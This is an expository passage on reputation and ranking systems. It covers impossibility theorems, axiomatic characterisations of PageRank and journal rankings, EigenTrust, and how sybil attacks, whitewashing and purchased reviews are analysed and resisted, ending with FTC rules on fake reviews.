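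Tennenholtz's published proof sketch instead rules out the tie between a and b by assuming that members with equally good backers must tie. His transitivity postulate does not imply this, but the theorem holds without that assumption.

PageRank ranks the members in the order a, b, c, d, so on this graph it satisfies transitivity but violates weak monotonicity. It places a above b only because of d, whom nobody backs.

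Tennenholtz shows that the clash remains even if we rank only graphs in which a chain of arrows leads from every member to every other, which excludes d, and apply weak monotonicity only when X has at most one more backer than Y. Suppose that a backs b and c, b backs c, c backs d, and d backs a. Transitivity allows only the order c, d, a, b and the same order with c and d tied. If c and d are not tied, c ranks above d although both of c's backers rank below d's. If they are tied, d ranks above a although their backers are tied.

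### Giving up one postulate

Any two of the postulates are compatible. A rule that places everyone level satisfies generality and weak monotonicity, since it never ranks anyone above anyone else. A rule that ranks only those graphs that have a suitable order satisfies the other two. For generality and transitivity, Tennenholtz describes an algorithm that starts from the number of backers and then refines the order:

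1. Rank members by how many backers they have.
2. Look for a tied group in which one member's backers are more important than another's, judged by the current ranking. Pick a member of the group whose backers nobody else's in the group surpass.
3. Move this member above the rest of the group, together with any others in it whose backers are equally important.
4. Repeat until no tied group can be split.

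In the four-member graph, a has two backers, b and c have one each, and d has none. Member a backs b, and b backs c. Since a ranks above b, the algorithm moves b above c and stops with the ranking a, b, c, d.

The algorithm must stop, because it only splits ties and a group of n members can split at most n − 1 times. It also never has to undo a step. Suppose we list the backers of X and Y in order of rank, and the algorithm has moved X above Y because one of X's backers outranks the backer of Y in the same position. Later steps preserve that advantage, so Y's backers can never become more important than X's.

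Tennenholtz defends giving up weak monotonicity by arguing that many minor backers may reasonably outweigh one important one. That is plausible for twenty minor backers, but his algorithm also lets two outweigh one, because it ranks by the number of backers first and uses their reputations only to break ties. Someone who buys a few citations from unknown papers would therefore still overtake someone with fewer citations from famous papers.

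### When the arrows are complaints

Complaints lower a member's reputation, and they lower it more when the accuser is more reputable. When a evaluates b and b evaluates c, praise gives the ranking c, b, a, from highest to lowest, while complaints give a, c, b. If c also complains about a fourth member, d, the second ranking becomes a, c, d, b. Member d ranks below c because c is a more credible accuser than b, and above b because b's accuser, a, is the most credible.

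Tennenholtz restates the postulates for complaints. Under transitivity, a member whose accusers are more reliable ranks lower. Under weak monotonicity, if X ranks below Y and transitivity does not require it, at least one of X's accusers must rank above one of Y's.

Again, no rule satisfies all the postulates. The proof reuses the five-arrow graph above, but each arrow is now a complaint. Member a accuses b and c, b accuses c, c accuses d, and d accuses a. Transitivity allows only two rankings, which are d, b, a, c from highest to lowest and the same ranking with a and c level. The first ranks c below a, although c's accusers, a and b, both rank below a's accuser, d. The second ranks b below d, although their accusers, a and c, are level. Any two of the postulates can still be satisfied together, and a slightly revised version of the algorithm satisfies generality and transitivity.

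Tennenholtz's last case allows both praise and complaints. One member's record is stronger than another's if its backers are at least as important and its accusers are no more reliable, and at least one of these comparisons is strict. Weak monotonicity then requires an advantage in either the backers or the accusers. As before, any two of the three postulates can hold together, but not all three. The conflict carries over because this case includes graphs that contain only praise, where the postulates already clash.

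### Why local comparisons are not enough

Altman and Tennenholtz replaced weak monotonicity with a condition they call *ranked independence of irrelevant alternatives*. It requires the order of two members to depend only on how their backers compare in rank. If a member with one strong backer ranks above a member with two weak ones, the same must hold for every such pair in every graph.

They also strengthened transitivity to require that members with equally good backers tie. On the four-member graph, this leaves only the order a, b, c, d. They proved that the stronger transitivity and ranked independence are incompatible when there are four or more members. Two graphs with members p, q, s and t show why.

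| | Who backs whom | Order that transitivity requires |
|---|---|---|
| Graph 1 | s and t each back p and q; p and q each back s | s, then p and q level, then t |
| Graph 2 | the same, and p, q and s also back t | t, then p and q level, then s |

In both graphs, p and q tie because they have the same backers. In graph 1, t comes last because it has no backers, and s ranks above p. If s ranked no higher than p, then p's backers, s and t, would be worse than s's backers, p and q, so s would have to rank above p, which is a contradiction.

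In graph 2, t ranks above s because t has both of s's backers, p and q, and is also backed by s. It also ranks above p. If p ranked at least as high as t, we could match p's backers, s and t, with t's backers s and p. Since t would still have q left over, t would rank above p, which is a contradiction. Similarly, p ranks above s. If it did not, p's backers, s and t, would be better than s's backers, p and q, so p would rank above s, which is again a contradiction.

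In each graph, p has one backer at the top of the ranking and one at the bottom, while s has two in the middle. Ranked independence requires p and s to have the same order in both graphs, but s ranks higher in graph 1 and p ranks higher in graph 2.

With five or more members, the clash persists even when transitivity applies only to backers who support the same number of others. Altman and Tennenholtz show that it also persists when everyone backs exactly one member, and when members form two groups, such as buyers and sellers, that rate only each other. They conclude that a transitive system has to calculate with numbers, as PageRank does, or use the whole graph at once.

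If transitivity is dropped, counting backers is the only rule that satisfies ranked independence, treats all backers alike, and breaks a tie in favour of a member who gains a backer. A compromise is the *recursive in-degree* system, which ranks members by their number of backers and breaks ties by the position of the strongest backer. Each member's score is a string of digits: the member's number of backers, then that of the strongest backer, then that of the strongest backer's strongest backer, and so on. In the four-member graph, a's score begins 2, 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, b's begins 1, 2, 1, 1, and c's begins 1, 1, 2, 1. The order is again a, b, c, d. This system satisfies ranked independence and a weaker kind of transitivity, which requires one member to rank strictly above another only when every backer of the lower member has a better counterpart among the backers of the higher one.

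### Ranking journals by their citations

Francis Narin and Gabriel Pinski applied the same circular idea to scientific journals in 1976, two decades before PageRank. In their *invariant method*, each journal passes its influence to the journals it cites, in proportion to how often it cites each one, without damping. A journal's score is its resulting influence divided by its number of articles.

Suppose that journals A and B each publish 100 articles and make 100 references. A makes 90 of its references to itself and 10 to B, while B makes 60 to itself and 40 to A. A therefore passes a tenth of its influence to B and receives four tenths of B's. The two flows balance only if A has four times as much influence as B. A plain count of citations would give A 130 and B 70.

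Palacios-Huerta and Volij proved that the invariant method is the only one with four properties:

- *Invariance to reference intensity*: multiplying all of a journal's references by the same number changes nothing.
- *Weak homogeneity*: with two journals that have equally many articles and references, the ratio of their scores equals the ratio of the references each receives from the other, as in the example of A and B.
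- *Weak consistency*: when all journals are the same size and make equally many references, we can remove one without changing the other scores, provided that we redirect the references it received to the journals it cited. If B gave it six references and it cited C twice as often as D, then B now gives four more to C and two more to D.
- *Invariance to splitting*: if journals split into identical parts, each part has the same score as the original.

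The invariance properties let us compare all journals on the same basis. Weak consistency then lets us remove journals until two remain, and weak homogeneity gives the ratio of their scores.

PageRank lacks some of these properties. With a damping factor of 0.85, journal A's score is 2.6 times B's instead of 4 times, because both journals also receive the fixed amount.

In *The Views of a Sceptic*, a reply to Palacios-Huerta and Volij, Serrano (2004) identifies another property that the invariant method violates and that cannot be added to their list of axioms. He also doubts that these axioms remain attractive once we distinguish between types of citation.

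### What singles out PageRank

Palacios-Huerta and Volij's axioms refer to numerical scores. Altman and Tennenholtz (2005), in *Ranking Systems*, wanted axioms that mention only the graph and the order of its members. They used five:

- *Isomorphism*: members' names do not matter.
- *Self edge*: a member who starts to back itself moves ahead of anyone it was level with, and the order of the others does not change.
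- *Vote by committee*: a member can replace its direct support by backing a committee of new members, each of whom backs the same members it used to back.
- *Collapsing*: two members who back the same others, and have no backers in common, can merge into one without changing the order of the rest.
- *Proxy*: suppose that several equally ranked members back only v, and v backs equally many others. We can remove v and connect each backer directly to one of those others.

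On graphs in which everyone can reach everyone else, PageRank without damping is the only ranking with all five properties. The proof compares any two members by removing the others one at a time, using the axioms to show that each removal preserves the order of the two. This leaves only links between the two members and links from each member to itself. After some further duplication, the two have equal numbers of links to each other, and the one with more links to itself ranks higher. The theorem describes PageRank but is not an argument for using it, because the self-edge axiom lets members gain by voting for themselves, which few people would want.

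The theorem does not hold with damping, because a committee or a proxy adds or removes a step in the chain, and each step loses 15 per cent of what passes through it. *Axiomatic Characterization of PageRank* (Was and Skibski, 2020) gives six axioms for the full version, which includes damping. In that version each member has a weight of its own, which is the 0.15 in the formula above.

- *Node deletion*: removing a member with no links in either direction changes nobody else's score.
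- *Edge deletion*: removing one of a member's links does not affect anyone who cannot be reached from that member.
- *Edge multiplication*: replacing each of a member's links by the same number of copies changes nothing.
- *Edge swap*: if two members have equal scores and equally many links, they can exchange the targets of one link each, and no score changes.
- *Node redirect*: if two members have identical outgoing links, merging them adds up their scores and leaves the others unchanged.
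- *Baseline*: a member without any links scores its own weight.

Roughly, edge swap makes the value of a link depend only on the score and the number of links of the member it comes from. Edge multiplication makes that value depend on the link's share of the member's links, so copying all of them has no effect. Node redirect makes the value proportional to the member's score, because a merged member must pass on as much as the two members it replaces did. A link therefore transfers the member's score divided by its number of links, times a constant called the damping factor. The axioms don't fix this constant, although the example with six members shows that it can change who ranks higher.

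If we drop any one axiom, other measures also satisfy the rest. Without node redirect, for example, one such measure is the fractional citation count plus the member's own weight, which ignores the raters' reputations.

The axioms also show where PageRank is the wrong choice. Was and Skibski discuss using it to find the best tennis player in history, with a link from the loser to the winner of each match. By edge multiplication, the top player would still come first if each of their losses were replaced by a thousand losses to the same opponent. This axiom makes sense for web pages because links are easy to add, but it is unsuitable for tennis, where each loss is evidence of how good a player is.

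Related measures, such as eigenvector centrality, give each link the backer's full score instead of a share of it. Was and Skibski think these measures suit things that spread along all links at once, such as news or infections, while PageRank suits a web surfer or a sum of money, which can follow only one link at a time.

PageRank can also reward dishonest support. In the four-member graph, b backs c and scores 1.28. If b switches its support from c to a, which backs b, then a's score rises to 1.92 and b's rises to 1.78. Member c's score falls from 1.24 to 0.15, although c itself has not changed.

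### EigenTrust

Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, adapted the idea to file-sharing networks, where users download files directly from one another and some supply fake or infected ones. Users rate each download +1 or −1. The algorithm adds up each user's ratings of each supplier and replaces negative totals with 0. It then divides each user's totals by their sum, so that everyone has one unit of trust to distribute. Otherwise malicious users could give one another arbitrarily high ratings.

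A user's global trust is the sum of the trust others place in them, weighted by those others' own global trust. As in PageRank, this describes a random walk, but the jumps lead only to a few users whom the designers trust in advance, such as the network's founders. Users who have rated nobody positively count as trusting only these few. Newcomers whom nobody has rated have no global trust, so a cheat gains nothing by returning under a new name.

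The jumps are the main defence against groups who praise only one another. Suppose honest users mistakenly give such a group 1 per cent of their trust and the group gives none back. Without jumps, the random walk eventually enters the group and never leaves, so the group ends up with all the trust. If the walk jumps back to the founders on 15 per cent of its steps, the group's share is about 5 per cent. If honest users mistakenly give the group 5 per cent of their trust, its share rises to 22 per cent. The defence depends on the choice of founders, because a group member chosen as a founder would receive trust directly.

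The network has no central server, so Kamvar and colleagues assign several other users to compute each user's score, and a majority vote settles disagreements. In a simulated network of 1,000 users, the scores converged in fewer than ten rounds. The system greatly reduced downloads of fake files even when 70 per cent of users belonged to a malicious group.

Simone, Škorić and Zannone (2012) point out in *Flow-based reputation* that the division of trust discards information. In their example, Alice has had 1,000 transactions with each of Bob, Charlie and David. The last column of the table shows her average rating, rescaled so that 0 is entirely negative, 0.5 is neutral and 1 is entirely positive.

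| Case | Supplier | Positive | Neutral | Negative | EigenTrust share | Rescaled average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bob | 1 | 999 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.50 |
| 1 | Charlie | 9 | 991 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.50 |
| 1 | David | 0 | 100 | 900 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 2 | Bob | 100 | 900 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.55 |
| 2 | Charlie | 900 | 100 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| 2 | David | 200 | 600 | 200 | 0 | 0.50 |

EigenTrust gives Charlie nine tenths of Alice's trust whether she was satisfied nine times or 900 times, and it gives David none whether he was terrible or average. That is acceptable for a search engine, which only has to rank results, but a buyer also needs to know whether the top-ranked seller is any good.

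Simone and colleagues propose a metric that keeps the negative ratings and returns an absolute score. It scales every aggregated rating to between 0 and 1, weights it by the rater's reputation, and mixes the result with a starting reputation that the system's owner sets from direct knowledge. Simone and colleagues prove that the metric's equations always have exactly one solution.

### Good suppliers and good judges

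All these systems assume that people with good reputations are also good judges of others. Kamvar and colleagues argue that users who supply honest files are likely to give honest ratings. Simone and colleagues make the same assumption but note that these are different kinds of trust. The assumption fits some settings better than others. An excellent plumber may know which electricians are good, but a seller who ships parcels on time has no special insight into other sellers.

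*Trust-based recommendation systems* (Andersen, Borgs and colleagues, 2008) separates raters from the items they rate. In its model, an arrow means that one person trusts another's opinion, and some people have voted for or against an item outside the network. For a person who has not voted, the system uses a random walk that starts with them and follows arrows until it reaches a voter. The system recommends whichever verdict the walk is more likely to reach.

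Suppose Alice trusts Ben and Carla, who have not tried a restaurant. Ben trusts only Dan, who liked it. Carla trusts Dan, Eve and Finn, and both Eve and Finn disliked it. A random walk from Alice along these trust links ends at Dan with probability 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/3 = 2/3, so Alice gets a favourable recommendation even though two of the three voters disliked the restaurant.

Andersen and colleagues prove that the random walk is the only system with six properties. One is edge multiplication, meaning that duplicating all of a person's arrows changes nothing. Another is that a person whose trusted contacts all vote in favour can be treated as having voted in favour too. The system is also incentive compatible, meaning that a group who want others to share their opinion cannot gain by misreporting their votes or whom they trust. Because the walk stops at the first voter it reaches, it ignores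 voters' own arrows, so voters cannot use them to steer anyone. Personalised PageRank, in which the walk keeps restarting from the person who asked, lacks this protection.

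## Fake identities and purchased reviews

Weighting raters by their reputation protects a system only if each account belongs to a different person. Where accounts are free, a seller can open twenty and praise himself from all of them. Computer scientists call this a sybil attack and each false identity a sybil. In whitewashing, a member abandons an account with a bad reputation and registers again under a new name. Friedman, Resnick and Sami (2007) analyse both, along with careless and dishonest feedback, in *Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems*.

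### Why newcomers start at the bottom

In *Network Economics*, a set of lecture slides based on that chapter, Loiseau (2016) uses a simple game to explain whitewashing. Members of a community meet in random pairs, and each either cooperates or cheats. Two cooperators earn 1 each, and two cheaters earn nothing. When a cheater meets a cooperator, the cheater earns 2 and the cooperator loses 1.

If everyone can see who has cheated before, and nobody cooperates with a known cheat, then cheating gains 1 today but loses 1 in every later round. Anyone who values the next round at least half as much as this one therefore has no reason to cheat. Without shared records, only the victim can punish the cheat. In a community of 100, the two meet again once in 99 rounds on average, so members would have to value the next round at least 99 per cent as much as this one to have no reason to cheat.

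Free accounts make the shared records useless. A member who cheats in every round and re-registers each time earns 2 per round, twice as much as an honest member. A fee for each new name prevents this if it outweighs the gain of 1 from cheating. For someone who values the next round at 90 per cent of this one, any fee above 1.11 is enough. But a fee also keeps out honest people who can't afford it. Traupman describes a variant in which users instead spend computing time or solve a puzzle that is hard for software. This mainly deters people who want hundreds of accounts.

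In 2001 Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick found that when new names are free, newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting poor treatment from established members. In the game above, established members would cheat newcomers, who have to cooperate anyway to earn a good record. A newcomer then loses 1 in the first round instead of earning 1, so taking a new name lowers a member's payoff by 2. This loss exceeds the gain from cheating unless the member cares less than half as much about the next round as about this one.

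This protection reduces the community's total earnings. When an established member cheats a newcomer, the pair earns 1 in total instead of 2, even if the newcomer is honest. *Cheap Pseudonyms*, a set of seminar slides on the argument, contrasts this treatment of newcomers with trusting them until they prove untrustworthy.

Treating newcomers well and punishing them only after somebody has cheated works if nobody ever cheats by mistake. People sometimes do, and in a large community it happens in almost every round, so the punishment would rarely stop. Friedman and Resnick proved that when mistakes have a small but lasting probability, no equilibrium sustains significantly more cooperation than paying dues does. To do better, a community has to change the conditions, by charging for names or by letting members commit to a name that they cannot replace.

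Later work covers members who can alter their records without leaving. Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2019), in *Robust Cooperation with First-Order Information*, assume that members see what their partner did in the past but not to whom. If members can also erase their records, cooperation does not occur in any strict equilibrium, meaning one in which each member would be worse off by behaving differently.

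Pei (2024), in *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records*, considers a wider class of equilibria and lets members erase individual entries from their records. Members who expect to stay for a very long time still almost always cheat. Some cooperation is possible among members with intermediate lifespans, but only if cheating gains more against a cooperator than against another cheat. Longer lives can therefore reduce cooperation, whereas in most theories of reputation a longer future improves behavior.

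### Copying the whole network

Fake identities, or sybils, can create a good reputation, whereas whitewashing only gets rid of a bad one. PageRank is easy to manipulate with sybils because it gives every member, including fakes, a small fixed amount of score. In the four-member network where a backs b, b backs c, c backs a and d backs a, b scores 1.28, or 32 per cent of the total. If b stops backing c, creates ten fake members and exchanges backing with each of them, its score rises to 6.4, or 46 per cent of the new total.

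EigenTrust gives the fixed amount of trust only to a few founders, so fake accounts add none of their own. But a member can still recirculate trust by exchanging it with a fake account. If 15 per cent of the trust leaks away at each step, this can multiply what the member receives from others by up to 3.6.

Alice Cheng and Eric Friedman call a reputation function rank-sybilproof if nobody can use fake identities to catch up with a member who was ahead of them. A function is *symmetric* if it uses only the pattern of arrows and ignores who the members are. Cheng and Friedman showed in 2005 that no symmetric function is rank-sybilproof unless it always gives everyone the same reputation.

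The proof works by copying the network. Take d, who is last in the four-member example.

1. d invents three fakes, a′, b′ and c′, who back one another exactly as a, b and c do. d now backs both a and a′.
2. The network consists of two identical halves that meet at d. If we swap the names of the real members with those of their copies, the arrows look the same as before.
3. A symmetric function must therefore give a′ the same reputation as a, b′ the same as b, and c′ the same as c.
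4. Whichever real member now ranks highest has a fake twin at the same level. Unless d itself is ahead of them all, d owns an identity that shares first place.

Under PageRank, a and a′ both score 1.17. The argument does not depend on a particular formula, so it applies to any symmetric function.

Copying a network of a million members would be conspicuous, but Loiseau also gives a stronger theorem, in which the attacker can add only one fake identity and can split the trust received from others between the two identities, as long as the total stays the same. Even then, no symmetric function resists every such attack.

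### Trust that flows from one member

The copying argument fails if the function treats one real member differently from everyone else. The *max-flow* method does this by measuring reputation relative to a chosen starting member. Each arrow is like a pipe whose capacity is the amount of trust the arrow represents. A member's reputation is the largest flow that can reach them from the starting member.

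Suppose Sam trusts Ann with 3 units and Bill with 2. Ann trusts Vera with 2, and Bill trusts her with 4. At most 2 units can reach Vera through Ann, because Ann trusts Vera with only 2, and at most 2 through Bill, because Sam trusts Bill with only 2. Vera's reputation with Sam is therefore 4.

Vera could invent a thousand fake identities that give her unlimited praise, but praise counts only if it starts from Sam. Every unit that reaches Vera or a fake must pass through Sam's arrow to Bill or Ann's arrow to Vera, which together carry only 4 units. None of her identities can therefore score above 4. Loiseau calls this property value-sybilproof.

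Vera can still overtake a rival by lowering the rival's reputation. Suppose Sam trusts Vera with 4 and Will with 2, and Vera trusts Will with 3. Will's reputation is 5, with 2 units coming directly from Sam and 3 through Vera, and Vera's is 4. If she withdraws her trust, Will's reputation drops to 2, below hers. Max-flow is therefore not rank-sybilproof, although it is value-sybilproof.

*PathRank* prevents this too. It ranks members by the length of the shortest chain of trust from the starting member, so people Sam trusts directly come first, followed by people they trust. If the shortest chain to somebody passes through Vera, that person is further from Sam than she is. Vera's arrows therefore affect only people who already rank below her. Fakes don't help her either, because they can be no closer to Sam than she already is.

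When reputation is computed from each member's own chains of trust, there is no longer one public ranking. If Alice's chains lead to one group of traders and Bob's lead to another, a trader can have a high reputation with Alice and none with Bob, and both scores are correct. A site could publish the ranking from a single member's point of view, but that member would have great power, and sellers would have a strong reason to bribe them. A newcomer also has no reputation with a member if nobody in that member's circle knows them. Stokkink and colleagues accept this, and their model of file-sharing networks includes the axiom that reputation must start from nothing.

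Max-flow also limits each identity's reputation, but not the total across identities. If a file-sharing network lets a member with a reputation of 4 download 4 files on credit, Vera can pass her 4 units to each of 100 fakes in turn. Each fake then has a reputation of 4, so together they can download 400 files. In 2011 Sven Seuken and David Parkes showed that mechanisms with three particular properties cannot prevent attacks whose profits grow without limit. *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* proves that this result no longer holds under stricter definitions of profit, and proposes a minimal set of requirements that would make such attacks impossible.

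### Lying about other members

A member can also manipulate a reputation graph without creating fake identities, by misreporting whom they trust. Loiseau calls a function rank-strategyproof if no member can improve their own rank by misreporting, and monotonic if gaining a backer never lowers a member's rank. No function that is both monotonic and symmetric is rank-strategyproof, apart from those that rank everyone equally.

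With only two members, a and b, a symmetric function must rank them equally if neither backs the other. If a then truthfully backs b, and backing affects the ranking in this case, b moves ahead, so a ranks higher by staying silent. PageRank has this problem, and PathRank avoids it by giving up symmetry.

Unlike hotel guests, who do not compete with the hotels they rate, members of a reputation graph compete with one another, so any honest praise they give may help a rival.

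### Robust scores throw away evidence

PathRank resists manipulation because it ranks sellers only by the length of the shortest path from Sam. A seller with one backer among Sam's direct contacts ranks level with a seller who has fifty, and above a seller whose thousand backers are all one step further away. PageRank uses all those arrows, but it is easy to manipulate.

Tang, Seuken and Parkes (2010), in *Hybrid Transitive Trust Mechanisms*, study this trade-off. They measure how informative a mechanism is, meaning how accurately it combines members' reports, and then mix informative mechanisms with robust ones. Suppose that PageRank scores add up to 1 and that manipulation can raise a member's score by at most 0.5. If a site gives PageRank a weight of 20 per cent and gives the other 80 per cent to a value-sybilproof score that also resists misreporting, no member can gain more than 0.1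 by manipulation, which may be too little to be worth the effort. In simulated markets with risky transactions and cooperative, malicious and strategic members, hybrids led to better overall results than any earlier mechanism.

Another approach scores members by *hitting time*, which is how long a random walk takes to reach them for the first time. Where the walk goes afterwards makes no difference, so the circle of fakes that kept returning the walk to b would not help. But if the walk can restart at any member, it can also restart at b's fakes, which lead straight to b. Liu, Parkes and Seuken note in *Personalized Hitting Time for Informative Trust Mechanisms Despite Sybils* that members can still gain a lot from fakes in that case, and propose a personalised version instead.

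### Making raters earn their influence

Sites that recommend films or articles face a similar choice between using a new account's ratings and ignoring them. In *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*, Resnick and Sami propose a compromise called the influence limiter. It tracks each rater's effect on the site's predictions for a particular user. When a rater's opinion changes a prediction and the user later rates the item, the site can check whether the change made the prediction better or worse.

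The harm a rater's next opinion can do is then limited to the good their earlier opinions have done, plus a small starting allowance. To limit the total damage from n fake accounts to c, the site gives each account an allowance of c/n. A fake account can build up credit with helpful ratings and use it on a harmful one, but its net damage never exceeds the allowance.

Suppose a site wants to limit the total damage from 1,000 fake raters to 10, so each rater's allowance is 0.01. The site predicts that Tess will like a film with probability 0.5, and a new rater's opinion would raise this to 0.9. Error is the squared gap between the prediction and the truth. If Tess dislikes the film, the change would raise the error from 0.25 to 0.81, an increase of 0.56. The limiter lets the prediction rise only to about 0.51, because a larger move could add more than 0.01 to the error.

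If the rater is honest and Tess likes the film, this caution wastes most of a good opinion, but the rater's credit roughly doubles to 0.02. With further correct opinions it grows to 0.04, 0.07 and 0.14, and after seven correct opinions it is 0.63, which is enough for full influence. To withstand a million fakes instead of 1,000, the site would have to cut the allowance to 0.00001. An honest rater would then need about ten more correct opinions, because doubling ten times multiplies the credit by about a thousand.

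This limits how much information is lost from honest raters. Resnick and Sami prove that the amount the limiter discards from each one grows at most in proportion to the logarithm of n/c, and that every system with the same protection must, in the worst case, discard an amount that grows at the same rate. Random guessers are hard to distinguish from informed raters until there are many ratings to compare, so a system that limits guessers must also limit informed raters at first.

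So no useful recommender can resist an unlimited number of fakes, because it would have to discard everything that honest raters know. A site therefore needs to make new accounts harder to create or check them, as well as use a good function. The limiter also counts only the immediate effect of a rating, so an attacker might get around it by rating an item in a way that distorts how the site interprets later ratings. Resnick and Sami consider this a greater danger on recommender sites than in financial markets, because the attacker can easily work out what the algorithm will do.

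### Buying reviews from real customers

An attacker can buy opinions from real people instead of inventing fake ones. Resnick and Sami mention a market in which publishers paid users of the news site Digg to vote for their articles. Such voters may have long, honest records, so checks on new accounts do not stop them.

In *The Market for Fake Reviews*, He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio (2022) studied the trade in fake Amazon reviews. Sellers recruited customers in large private Facebook groups and refunded them after they bought the product and left a five-star review. The researchers tracked the ratings, prices and sales ranks of about 1,500 products advertised in these groups. Because they saw the recruitment itself, they didn't have to guess from the wording which reviews were fake.

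Sellers bought reviews for many kinds of products, including some that already had many reviews and high ratings. Buying reviews raised a product's average rating and number of reviews, but only for a short time. To measure the effect on sales, the researchers used a brief change in Amazon's policy on deleting reviews, and found that buying reviews increased sales substantially. After sellers stopped buying reviews, average ratings fell and the share of one-star reviews rose, especially for newer products. This suggests that the sellers were mostly promoting poor products, since buyers of a good but unknown product would have kept praising it.

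A seller might buy reviews early because a product with few ratings needs fewer of them to raise its mean. A product with ten ratings and a mean of 3.5 needs 20 five-star reviews to reach 4.5. If each review costs the seller a $15 refund, the total is $300. With 1,000 ratings, the same improvement takes 2,000 reviews and $30,000. A prior that adds imaginary ratings makes buying early more expensive, but it also slows the rise of new products' scores when their reviews are honest.

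*Detecting Fake-Review Buyers Using Network Structure* (2022), by the same researchers, uses the reputation graph to detect sellers who buy reviews. Sellers who recruit in the same groups get the same reviewers, so their products form unusually dense clusters in a network that links products reviewed by the same people. A seller can easily reword a bought review but would have more trouble finding reviewers who work for no other seller.

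Language models have made fake reviews even easier to write. Pangram Labs, which sells software for detecting machine-written text, reported in 2025 that about 3 per cent of nearly 30,000 Amazon reviews were machine-written. This figure doesn't measure fraud, because honest customers may use a chatbot to tidy up their reviews and paid reviewers may write without one. Also, if the software wrongly flagged even 1 per cent of human-written reviews, about a third of the flagged reviews would be false alarms.

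### Rules against fake reviews

In July 2022 Amazon sued the administrators of more than 10,000 Facebook groups that it accused of arranging fake reviews. American law became more specific in October 2024, when the Federal Trade Commission's rule on consumer reviews and testimonials took effect. It bans businesses from writing, buying or selling fake reviews, including AI-generated reviews of experiences nobody had. It also bans threats to suppress criticism, payments that depend on whether a review is positive or negative, and reviews by company insiders who don't disclose their connection.

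A business may still pay for reviews if the payment doesn't depend on their content. Airbnb's experiment with $25 coupons would meet this condition, but a refund in exchange for five stars would not. The rule generally doesn't make a site liable for merely hosting fake reviews, so it gives sites little new reason to look for them.

Courts can impose penalties of more than $50,000 for each knowing violation. In December 2025 the commission warned ten companies that they might be breaking the rule. Because a bought review is cheap, even a small chance of a penalty could greatly increase its expected cost. If a review costs $15 and the chance of a $50,000 penalty is 1 in 1,000, the expected cost rises from $15 to $65. This applies only to sellers that American courts can reach.
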